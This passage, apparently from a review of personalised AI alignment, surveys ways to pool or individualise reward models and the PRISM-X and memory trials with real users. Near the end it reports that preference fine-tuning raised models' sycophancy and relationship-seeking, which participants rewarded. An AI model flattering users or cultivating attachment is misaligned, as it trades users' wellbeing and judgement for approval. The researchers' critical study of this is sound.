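These results mostly show what can go wrong, and ordinary populations may be much easier to serve. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility when people's differences from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because the grant matters enormously to some students and hardly at all to others. Many differences in taste, however, may come close to meeting it.

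Pooling can also do fairly well without that condition. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public set of chatbot answers as if three types of user had judged them, preferring long, medium and short text respectively. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with only 67.4% for direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. When all three types judged each pair and the researchers trained only on unanimous judgements, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. But a model can agree with the average and still serve the three groups poorly, because they want different lengths.

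Pooling is better when people want the same thing. Barreto and colleagues show that if all users agree, a reward model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and generally needs more data. People's preferences often overlap a lot, as in the toxicity study by Ali and colleagues, where training on everyone's ratings mattered far more than the raters' gender.

Data about each person are also scarce, even in datasets such as PRISM. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that training a separate reward model for each user works poorly because it can't draw on what users have in common. Splitting people into groups helps less than we might expect, because ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, and Brodkey and colleagues point out that learning each combination separately would fragment the data.

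Barreto and colleagues' error bound shows a further difficulty. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound stops shrinking at some point, however many judgements each one gives. For a fixed budget, it is lowest when each judgement comes from a newly drawn person. But one judgement says very little about the person who made it, so a developer has to balance learning about the population against learning about anyone in particular. (Methods that learn individual rewards from shared components try to do both.)

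Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. If Ruth and Dennis's city used a model to choose a street plan, the city couldn't build a separate one for each of them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) covers cases such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, where one person's outcome affects another's. Shirali and colleagues add that a common policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

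But a developer can make one decision for everyone without relying on anonymous data, by learning each person's preferences separately and then combining them with an explicit rule. This avoids the problem in the second example, at least if people's rewards are in comparable units. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the separate rewards and using the result to relabel the training data. They also show that recording which pairs of judgements came from the same person is enough for a partial correction. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a "jury" of personal reward models that vote on candidate answers, so that people can inspect and change the voting rule.

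Researchers disagree about which rule to use. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is free of value judgements. It draws on Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues would maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't show who is worst off. Adding 5 to every score in Ruth's reward model wouldn't change any of its predictions about her choices, but could make Dennis the worst-off person instead of her.

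A weighted average avoids this difficulty, because adding a constant to one person's scores raises every answer's total equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to support this method. If a society's preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't set the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally by default, but accept that a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people.

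## How can a single model be aligned to each person or group?

A pooled reward model has no input for the person, so it can't tell one person from another. Methods for aligning one model to each person add that input in different places. Some put a description of the person, or a few of their past choices, into the prompt. Others learn a short list of numbers for each person and feed it to the reward model or the language model. A few adjust the model's choice of words as it writes, or pass the question to several specialised models.

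Researchers usually test these methods by hiding some of a person's choices and trying to predict them, or by asking another AI model which answer suits the person better. The "people" are often artificial. Researchers may relabel existing data by a rule such as "always prefers the shorter answer", or have an AI model play a character. An artificial user follows its rule every time, so it is much easier to predict than a real person.

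### Describing the person in the prompt

The simplest method changes only the prompt. One version in *PRISM-X* adds the user's age, gender and employment status to it. This needs no training, and a new user only has to fill in a form. But these details predict little. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, even a full set of demographic details usually improved predictions by only a small, statistically insignificant amount. The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

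A label can also make the model's answers differ between groups that hardly differ on a question. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including such questions to check whether a model wrongly gives different answers to, for example, men and women.

A value profile, a written summary of the person's values, can replace the label. A model called the encoder writes the profile from the person's past ratings. A second model, the decoder, takes the profile and a new question and predicts the person's answer. Only the decoder needs training. In one example, the question is whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. The decoder gives "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stresses individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when the profile puts the collective good first.

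The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so all the results are for new users. The encoder can write a profile from as few as two ratings. A person can also read the profile and correct it, which isn't possible with a list of learned numbers. But several sets of values may explain the same ratings, and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. If Dennis keeps choosing replies that are both longer and friendlier, his profile might describe a love of detail when he was choosing them for their tone. Some people may also not want a system to infer their values and write them down.

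The third option is to put the past ratings themselves in the prompt. In the same study, this predicted new ratings better than the profiles did, but it makes the prompt longer for every question.

A person can also state a target directly. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the target is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for attributes such as care, fairness and authority. Given a few scored examples, a language model scores each candidate answer on every attribute, and the system picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target. This requires no training, and a new user only has to supply new numbers. The method outperformed two earlier approaches on test sets of 336 moral questions and 500 assistant requests, but the targets in these tests were lists of attributes, not the preferences of actual people. Few people could say whether their regard for authority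 is 0.3 or 0.6, and the system can only choose among answers that already exist.

### Training a model to learn from examples

Putting people's past choices in the prompt works only if the model can use them, and ordinary chat models often can't use them well. One reason is instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, finds that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgements and tends to make them give only a few different answers when many would be valid. Models without this tuning adapt better and give more varied answers, but they follow instructions poorly.

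*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) is an attempt to give one model both abilities. The developer trains the model once on more than 40 datasets, all in a common format, with tasks that require it to infer from the prompt what kind of answers to produce. For a new user, the developer puts that person's past answers in the prompt and does no further training.

The tests used data sources that did not appear in training. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models gave the correct answers more probability than the untuned originals did in 14 of 15 comparisons, and tied in the other. Their accuracy was equal in 10 comparisons, higher in 3 and lower in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, they matched the originals in 28 cases, did better in 4 and worse in 1. The method therefore mainly preserves an ability that instruction tuning usually damages. Sorensen also used it to build a system that predicts individuals'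 subjective judgements, and reports that this system was the most accurate available in 2025.

### A user as a mixture of shared preferences

Long prompts take a lot of compute, and a model may still fail to use the relevant parts. Many methods therefore represent each person with a user embedding. They assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few that many people share, so the embedding can be a list of weights, one for each shared preference.

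Suppose there are two shared preferences, one for brevity and one for warmth, and two answers to the question about car-free streets:

| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A, two plain sentences | 3 | 1 |
| Answer B, longer and friendlier | 1 | 3 |

A person who gives brevity the weight w gives warmth the weight 1 − w. Their score for an answer is

w × brevity + (1 − w) × warmth

Let Ruth's w be 0.2. Dennis has asked for short answers in his settings, so let his be 0.9. Their scores are

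Ruth: A = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, B = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6

Dennis: A = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, B = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Both people are comparing the same two answers, with the same marks for brevity and warmth, and only their weights differ. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ruth would choose B with probability σ(1.2), or 77%, and Dennis would choose A with probability σ(1.6), or 83%. If we averaged their weights, w would be 0.55 and the scores would be 2.1 and 1.9, nearly a tie, even though each person clearly prefers one answer.

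Real systems usually learn the shared preferences from training data, without researchers naming them in advance. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to a stable value or a social group. It may not match a recognisable trait such as warmth.

### Estimating a new user's weights

When a new user arrives, the shared preferences are already fixed, so the system has to estimate only the weights. Suppose Amira sees four pairs of answers that differ in the same way as A and B, and picks the shorter one three times. The short answer's lead in each pair is

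(3w + (1 − w)) − (w + 3(1 − w)) = 4w − 2

As with the pooled reward, the best fit makes the predicted rate equal the observed rate, so σ(4w − 2) = 0.75 and w ≈ 0.77. The system can now score any new answer for Amira, even on subjects she has never asked about.

Four choices are weak evidence, though. Someone who cared equally about brevity and warmth would choose between A and B at random, and would have a 31% chance of picking the short one at least three times out of four.

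The pairs Amira sees also matter. If one answer scored 3 on both brevity and warmth and the other scored 1 on both, the first would lead by 2 points whatever w was, so her choice would reveal nothing about her weights. A good pair to show a new user is one on which existing users disagree.

Finally, the weights need a limit. If Amira had picked the shorter answer all four times, the best fit would be the highest value allowed, w = 1. Without a cap, the weight would grow forever, because a larger weight always makes those four choices more probable. Methods deal with this by restricting the weights or by starting from an assumption about what weights people usually have.

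### Building the user into the language model

Personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO) puts the user embedding inside the language model itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build it from K shared vectors, v₁ to v_K. The embedding of user i is

e_i = w_i1 v₁ + w_i2 v₂ + … + w_iK v_K

The system places this embedding in front of the prompt, where it acts like about ten extra words that don't exist in any language. It also adds any text the user has written about themselves. Training adjusts the shared vectors, each user's weights and the language model together.

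The training objective extends direct preference optimisation. As the formula for the optimal policy implies, an answer's reward is λ times the logarithm of how much training has raised its probability, apart from a constant that cancels when we compare two answers. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the chosen answer's lead for user u is therefore

m(u) = λ ln(π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − λ ln(π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x))

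Training minimises the average of

−[α ln σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) ln σ(m(0))]

The first term trains the model to predict what this user chose. The second term uses the same choice but replaces the user with a generic user, numbered 0, so the generic embedding comes to represent what everyone has in common. The number α sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.5 in the paper's experiments with artificial users.

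A new user gets the generic embedding, plus whatever they have written about themselves. The method's main weakness is that the published version has no quick way to turn a new user's first few choices into a personal embedding.

One test used summaries of Reddit posts and ten annotators. The researchers replaced the annotators' real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, which the paper counts as ideal behaviour because an empty summary is the shortest possible. A real person who likes short summaries would disagree, but the rule "shorter is better" sets no minimum length.

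In a second test, GPT-4 simulated six users with different tastes and judged the results. P-DPO beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in 91% of comparisons on average. It also won 70% of comparisons against a model that was given each user's preference in words, though that model had not been fine-tuned on preferences.

The third test used PRISM. Ordinary fine-tuning and P-DPO both had access to participants' descriptions of themselves and what they wanted. GPT-4o, playing the participants, favoured P-DPO in 62% to 66% of cases. But there were only 76 cases, from 20 participants, and a tie counted as a win for both sides, so 50% was not the break-even point. (When PRISM participants later judged P-DPO themselves, it was only slightly better than a pooled model.)

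### Placing a newcomer among existing users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a reward model that addresses P-DPO's difficulty with new users. It represents each person as a mixture of K prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, as in the example with Ruth and Dennis. It learns the prototypes from everybody's choices and each person's weights from their own. For a new user, it fits only the K weights.

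The researchers tested PAL on the Reddit summaries, again with a majority who preferred longer summaries and a minority who preferred shorter ones. They gave PAL ten choices from each new user. The figures show how often each method predicted a choice correctly:

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate embedding for each user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
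| PAL, smaller version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, larger version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

P-DPO's advantage disappears for new users, while the larger version of PAL loses almost nothing. Even that version has about 6.3 billion fewer parameters than the P-DPO model. The task was very easy, though, since it only required telling two kinds of user apart by a single trait. It would be harder to infer a user's preferences from ten choices if there were many traits and people were inconsistent.

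PAL's main weakness is that it can't represent anyone whose preferences aren't a mixture of its prototypes. In the example, a user with w = 0 doesn't care about brevity, but no value of w describes a user who dislikes it. The developer would need to add another prototype, and would then have more weights to estimate from the same few choices.

One version of PAL also avoids the problem of the empty summaries. It gives each person an ideal point and scores answers by how close they come to it. It can therefore represent someone who prefers a summary of about 50 words to one of 5 or 500, which no fixed weight on brevity can do.

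*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, and estimates the weights from ten of their responses. In tests with people, the method's answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. The default answers were not personalised, so this result doesn't show how the method compares with other kinds of personalisation.

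Two earlier methods train a network to use a new person's data directly, without fitting weights for each person. Their models are now far out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later methods build on their designs.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that turns several of a person's comparisons into a list of numbers, z, with a measure of uncertainty for each. The reward model then uses z to score answers. Training favours accurate predictions but penalises the encoder for moving z far from a standard starting distribution without good evidence. The uncertainty estimates let the system choose the questions that would teach it most about a new user. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many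 questions.

A comparison reveals only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the learned rewards can be much larger for one user than for another. This makes it harder to train one model on all users' rewards. The team therefore replaced each raw reward with the chance that the user would prefer that answer to others in the data, which is in effect a Borda count for a single person.

The tests with language models used artificial users who each cared about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and left out the cases where all users agreed. With two types of user, accuracy rose from 47% for a pooled model to 76%. With four types and a smaller model, it rose only from 53% to 61%. The method seems to work less well for people with more complicated preferences. In 2026, another team trained it on data with 90 kinds of preference, and its accuracy was about 50% or lower on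 every test.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to groups. They train a small network on many groups to predict some of each group's survey answers from the others, so that it learns to generalise from a few answers. For a new group, the network needs 15 to 20 answered questions and no further training. Developers can use its predictions in place of a reward model.

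On questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the network's predictions for new American groups were 7.1% closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the next-best method. On an international survey covering 14 countries, they were 8.4% closer. The network also beat the other methods at predicting an individual's answers, given that person's answers to 12 of 30 questions. By contrast, adding a group's answers to the prompt made the language models of the time less accurate than giving them no information about the group. The main weakness is that all the tests were multiple-choice. A network that predicts how Nigerians answer a survey may not predict which of two long replies a Nigerian user would prefer.

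### Steering the model as it writes

All the embedding methods need training data from many people before they can serve anyone. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) needs data only from the user it is adapting to, and leaves the main model unchanged.

The method starts with a list of traits, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To measure how emotional an answer is, a small language model calculates how probable the answer is under two prompts, one for "an AI assistant" and one for "an emotional AI assistant". If the word "emotional" makes the answer more probable, the answer gets a positive score for that trait.

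For each trait, Drift then adds up how much higher the user's chosen answers scored than the rejected ones. To get the weights, it divides these totals by a common factor so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the totals were 3 for "concise" and −4 for "emotional", it would divide both by √(3² + 4²) = 5, giving weights of 0.6 and −0.8. Because this is simple arithmetic, a new user needs no training run.

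As the main model writes, it assigns a score to every possible next word. Drift adjusts each score by

(1 / β) × Σ pᵢ (hᵢ − h₀)

Here pᵢ is the user's weight for trait i, hᵢ is the small model's score for the word when its prompt names that trait, and h₀ is its score under the plain prompt. A smaller β makes the steering stronger. For this user, the steering makes words a concise assistant would use more likely and words an emotional one would use less likely.

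The researchers tested Drift on a set of artificial characters with thousands of choices each, and on six PRISM participants who had each made more than 50 comparisons. In one example, after seeing 50 of a user's choices, Drift predicted 70% of the choices it had not seen, and did better than a conventional reward model trained on 500. Six people are too few to show how well Drift works in general, and most PRISM participants made far fewer than 50 comparisons.

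Drift can't represent a preference that no trait on its list covers. The researchers start with 41 traits and keep the seven with the largest weights, so the small model has to run eight times for every word, once for each trait and once for the plain prompt. The rescaling also hides how strong a preference is. Totals of 0.3 and −0.4 would give the same weights as 3 and −4, so a nearly indifferent user would get as much steering as one with strong preferences.

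### Combining specialised models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains several small language models, each on writing that represents one community or culture, to work with a large general model. The large model draws on one group's model to steer its answers towards that group, or on several to cover a range of views. It needs no retraining, so the method works even when the large model's developer keeps its internal workings private.

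Each new group needs a body of writing that represents it, which may be hard to collect, particularly for people who belong to several groups. The small models also have to run alongside the large one, though this adds only modest computation if each small model has 7 billion parameters and the large model has hundreds of billions. An individual newcomer gets no personal model. Someone has to decide which community model should inform Ruth's answer, and people in the same community often disagree.

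Results that draw on several models also depend on how the developer divided people into communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every model has equal weight, splitting one outlook between two models doubles its influence, even though nobody's views have changed. A community that has no model is left out whatever the weights are.

### Scaling up to ninety preferences

Researchers have tested most of these methods on only a handful of artificial users or a single survey. AlignX is a much larger training set, with over 1.3 million examples. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes each preference along 90 dimensions, drawn from theories of personality and human needs, earlier alignment research and social media interest tags. On each dimension, a person may want more, want less or have no clear preference.

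The researchers train models on these data in two ways, both using a form of direct preference optimisation. In the first, the prompt contains raw information about the user (forum replies, past comparisons or a written description). In the second, a language model converts that information into directions on the 90 dimensions, and the prompt states only those that matter, such as a preference for detailed communication. Neither method requires more training for a new user, because the user's information goes into the prompt.

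The gains over ordinary chat models given the same information varied a lot between tests. On the six characters that GPT-4 had played in the P-DPO tests, the best version trained on all the data scored 82%, against 49% for the best untuned model. On PRISM it scored 68%, against 67%. A version trained on only 7% of the data scored 77% on PRISM, so more training of this kind doesn't always carry over to other data. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a success whenever the trained model leans further towards the preferred answer than a standard Llama model does, even if it still gives the other answer a higher probability.

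On AlignX's own test set, the method that works out the user's preference directions first had an accuracy of 71%. When the researchers gave it the correct directions, accuracy rose to 91%, which suggests that inferring a preference from what the user had written or chosen was harder than following it. With 16 forum replies or 16 comparisons as evidence, both methods were right only 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

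With written descriptions, accuracy was 88% to 91%, but this figure is misleading. A language model wrote each description by looking at the two answers and describing someone who would prefer one of them, so the description revealed the correct choice. About 93% of the examples also use constructed users rather than real ones. For these, the researchers designated one Reddit reply as preferred and assembled a user history from other replies with similar scores on the 90 dimensions. These histories are much more consistent than a real person's would be, yet the models still struggled to infer preferences from them.

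### Which methods learn from words and which from choices

The methods make different mistakes because they use different evidence. Custom instructions and the targets used by Adams and colleagues are both stated preferences. If a person describes an ideal they don't live up to, or forgets to mention something they take for granted, the model is aligned to an inaccurate or incomplete description. Group Preference Optimization could use choices between answers, but its published tests relied on surveys, which also measure what people say. Modular Pluralism learns from what communities have written, and an individual member's views may be quite different from those in the text.

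P-DPO's embeddings, PAL, variational preference learning, reward factorisation and Drift all learn from choices between answers. They can detect a preference only if the available answers differ in a way that reveals it, and they can confuse qualities that tend to occur together. For example, someone who picks the longer and warmer of two answers may want either quality. Value profiles also belong in this group because, although they are written in words, the words are not the person's own unless the person edited them. Whether Spectrum Tuning and AlignX belong in it depends on what goes into the prompt.

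Demographic labels are neither statements of preference nor choices. They are facts from which the model guesses.

P-DPO can use both what people write about themselves and the choices they make, but its training objective measures only how well the model predicts the choices. What people write therefore affects the result only as far as it helps predict their choices. If the two regularly conflict, the model will learn to follow the choices, though no one decided that it should.

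Dennis's weight of 0.9 on brevity came from his settings. But if he picked the longer answer in three out of four pairs like A and B, the calculation used for Amira would give him a weight of about 0.23, close to Ruth's. A system would then give him answer A if it relied on his settings and answer B if it relied on his choices.

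## Do people prefer a model aligned to them individually?

Most tests of these methods used simulated users or AI judges. *PRISM-X*, the most direct test with real people, brought PRISM participants back to talk to a model trained on their own earlier ratings. They preferred it to a generic model, but they liked a model trained on everyone's ratings almost as much.

### Four models, compared blind

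In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 participants from 52 countries returned. Each of them compared four models:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, as its maker Meta had released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after fine-tuning on all the PRISM ratings, with no information about who gave them.
- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but used P-DPO to learn an embedding for each participant as well.
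- The prompted model had no training on PRISM. Its prompt described the participant instead.

The researchers tried two kinds of description. One contained only demographic details, and the other added the participant's own written instructions and GPT-4o's summary of their past conversations and choices. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant either an 8-billion-parameter or a 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model.

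Participants compared the models four times, each time on a different topic: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message, saw four replies side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They didn't know which model was which, and the labels changed every time.

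| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating, compared with generic | Same, adjusted for length | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

If participants had chosen at random, each model would have received 25% of the first choices. The models ranked in the same order on every measure in the table, and the advantage of fine-tuning also held for emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. The subscription payments were hypothetical.

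### How much the individual data added

The individual model's lead over the pooled model was small on every measure. In first choices, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In the rankings after the full conversation, participants placed the individual model above the pooled one 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about two points, but they placed the individual model above the generic one 59% of the time and the pooled model above the generic one 58%.

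The difference in ratings, 1.46 points out of 100, was statistically significant, but it depends on how the researchers handled technical errors. In about 7% of conversations, a model showed an error message instead of a reply, and this happened most often to the pooled model. An error in place of the first reply lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The 1.46-point gap comes from an analysis that adjusts for errors statistically. It fell to 0.9 points when the researchers instead left out the affected conversations, and to 0.4 when they left out every participant who had seen an error. The lead in first choices, by contrast, roughly doubled when they left out the affected conversations and stayed about the same when they left out the affected participants.

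Participants also said which first reply felt most personalised to them, and 79% of the time they named their favourite. They were more likely to choose the pooled model's reply as the most personalised than that of the prompted model, even though only the prompted model had a description of them. People's sense that a model is personalised to them is therefore poor evidence that it has used their data, and may only mean that they like the answer.

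### Longer answers and more flattering ones

The researchers told every model to answer in around 50 words, but some kept closer to this length than others. First replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic one and 355 from the two fine-tuned ones. The odds that participants would choose a reply rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters.

Adjusting for length removes much of the difference between the models. After this adjustment, the pooled model did no better than the generic one in first choices, and the individual model did only slightly better. In the final rankings, the individual and pooled models each had 1.19 times the generic model's odds of coming first.

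This adjustment may go too far. If participants wanted more detail, longer answers were part of the improvement from fine-tuning. People may also talk longer with a model they already like, so the length of a conversation can be a result of their preference as well as a cause. First replies don't have this second problem, because their length was fixed before the participant reacted.

Length also explains most of the prompted model's poor results. With length taken into account, it did as well as the generic model in first choices and rankings, though participants still rated it about two points lower. Describing the user to the model therefore seems harmless, but these results don't show that it helps.

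The fine-tuned models' answers differed in style too. The researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the scores for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (a model presenting itself as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 points, and specificity by 0.46 points.

Among conversations of similar length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much fine-tuning changed each trait gives a rough estimate of what it gained from each: 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These are associations, so they can't prove what caused the higher ratings, but they suggest that participants mainly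 valued answers that dealt with their particular situation, and that flattery and friendliness helped as well.

The researchers worry about longer-term effects, citing evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less considerate towards others and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can lead to emotional attachment. In their own data, participants became slightly more sycophantic after a sycophantic reply, and the model then responded in kind. People who gave high ratings after a few minutes might not endorse these effects on reflection, so their ratings are an uncertain guide to their actual preferences.

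### Ratings and behaviour disagree

Each participant's explicit judgements were fairly consistent. The model they rated highest was also the one they would pay most for in 72% of cases. The researchers also recorded behaviour during the conversation, including which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening replies and how much they wrote to each. The favourite implied by this behaviour matched the one from the explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks among four models.

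Ratings and behaviour both count as revealed preferences, so a developer who wants to learn from revealed preferences still has to choose which to use. In this experiment the ratings are probably the better evidence, because participants had to talk to all four models and might have written first to whichever panel caught their eye, or written more to a model that had misunderstood them. The same ambiguity affects commercial assistants, where a long conversation can mean the user is enjoying it or the assistant keeps getting the answer wrong.

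### Which methods people accept

After the experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. Averaged over the three questions, the scores out of 100 were:

| What the assistant would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of its answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
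| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | 36 |

People were more comfortable with methods that ask for their preferences than with methods that infer them. They rated an assistant that learned from their chat history only 6 points lower for usefulness than one that followed their written instructions, but 15 points lower for control. These participants had just spent almost an hour rating AI answers for pay, and other people may find rating more of a chore.

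*PRISM-X* also tested whether stated preferences last. Participants saw the instructions they had written two years earlier for an imaginary model, and 92% agreed that these still represented what they wanted. Their wishes had changed very little even though they had gained much more experience with AI. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32% over the same period.

The 92% may be somewhat too high, because it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself. When the researchers invited participants to edit their instructions, 47% did, though most of the edits were small. Only requests for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

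### Could individual data add more under other conditions?

The experiment gave the individual model little information about each person's preferences. Each participant had provided about 50 ratings, typically from six conversations, and these were almost two years old. The answers they had rated were similar in length and, as Zhang and colleagues found, in the values they expressed. The new conversations also had a word limit, so they could show little about who prefers long or short answers.

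The pooled model may also have been adapting to individual participants. A model trained on everyone's ratings can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, so a participant's message gives it clues about their preferences. The researchers suggest that if participants came back with the same subjects and style as before, the pooled model may already have suited them. If so, individual data should help most when a message gives few clues about its author.

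An average can hide large gains for a few people. If one participant in ten had rated the individual model 15 points higher than the pooled one and everyone else had rated the two equally, the average gap would be 1.5 points, about what the researchers found. Someone with common tastes gains little from an individual model because the pooled model already serves them, but someone like Ruth might gain a lot. A fairer test of steerable pluralism would compare the two models separately for people whose past ratings were furthest from the average.

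Model size is another possible explanation, particularly for the prompted model. The researchers say that prompting probably works better with the strongest commercial models, and that they had not tried to optimise their prompts. But in the experiment, participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may have kept closer to the word limit, although the researchers did not establish this. Prompts with a fuller description of the participant did no better than prompts with only demographic details.

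The experiment also didn't include a model with both the pooled fine-tuning and a description of the user. The prompted model had the description but not the fine-tuning, so a developer can't tell from its low scores whether adding a description to a fine-tuned model would help.

### Trials of memory in newer assistants

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by putting remembered information into the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with much stronger models and people's real memories and questions. The 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. For each question, the same model wrote two answers, one with nine entries from the participant's profile and one without. The participant saw the two side by side and said which they would rather receive.

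The researchers varied how strongly they told the models to use the memories. The last three rows of the table show each model's results under the middle instruction.

| Condition | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
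| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |

Memory gave no clear advantage overall, and pushing the models to use it made the results worse. The results for individual models are less certain, because each rests on a small part of the 821 judgements, but they suggest that memory can help or hurt depending on how a model uses it. Participants tended to prefer the answer with memory when the memories were relevant to the question, and to reject it when the model made unwarranted assumptions about them. As in *PRISM-X*, the length of an answer also affected preferences, and so did the number of headings.

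These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 questions where memory had changed the answer most. For many ordinary questions, the two answers would have been much the same. People's choices were also inconsistent. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer 68% of the time, which limits how clearly any method could win.

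A longer trial found similarly little benefit. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had no personal information. People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but they didn't find the chatbot more useful, competent or likeable than the third group did, and they felt no closer to it. All three groups came to see it as more useful and competent over the five days.

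After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice. In the memory group, the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so being remembered can't explain the difference there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have changed how the chatbot talked. The group with survey profiles largely caught up over the following days.

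Each participant in this trial used only one kind of chatbot, so nobody could compare the chatbots directly, and a small difference in quality would be harder to detect than in *PRISM-X*. People asking for relationship advice also tend to explain their situation, which gives even a chatbot without memory much of the context it needs. Still, the result matches that of an earlier trial from 2025, described by Akbulut and colleagues and also led by PRISM's Hannah Rose Kirk. In that trial, access to past conversations did not make a chatbot more appealing, although it did make people see it more as a friend than a tool.

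Other studies are more favourable to personalisation. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants read 40 short scenes from daily life, each with a personalised and an unpersonalised response from an assistant, and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. The responses differed mostly in timing, style and how much the assistant did without asking. People preferred the reward factorisation method's answers to GPT-4o's default ones about as often.

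The studies may disagree partly because the assistants had different kinds of information. In the two favourable studies, the assistant adapted to how a person likes to be answered or helped, while in the memory trials it mostly received facts about the person's life and had to work out whether they mattered. This explanation is tentative, since the fuller prompts in *PRISM-X* included people's preferences about answers and still didn't help. But it fits what some participants said in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 ChatGPT users working on software. They valued memory that kept track of a project but were less comfortable with ChatGPT carrying personal information into unrelated conversations.

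Another weakness of the favourable studies is that neither included a model trained on many people's pooled preferences. In *PRISM-X*, the pooled model achieved most of the individual model's gain over the generic one without information about individual users. Comparing only the individual and generic models would have made personalisation look like a clear success.

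## Why do people's words and choices come apart?

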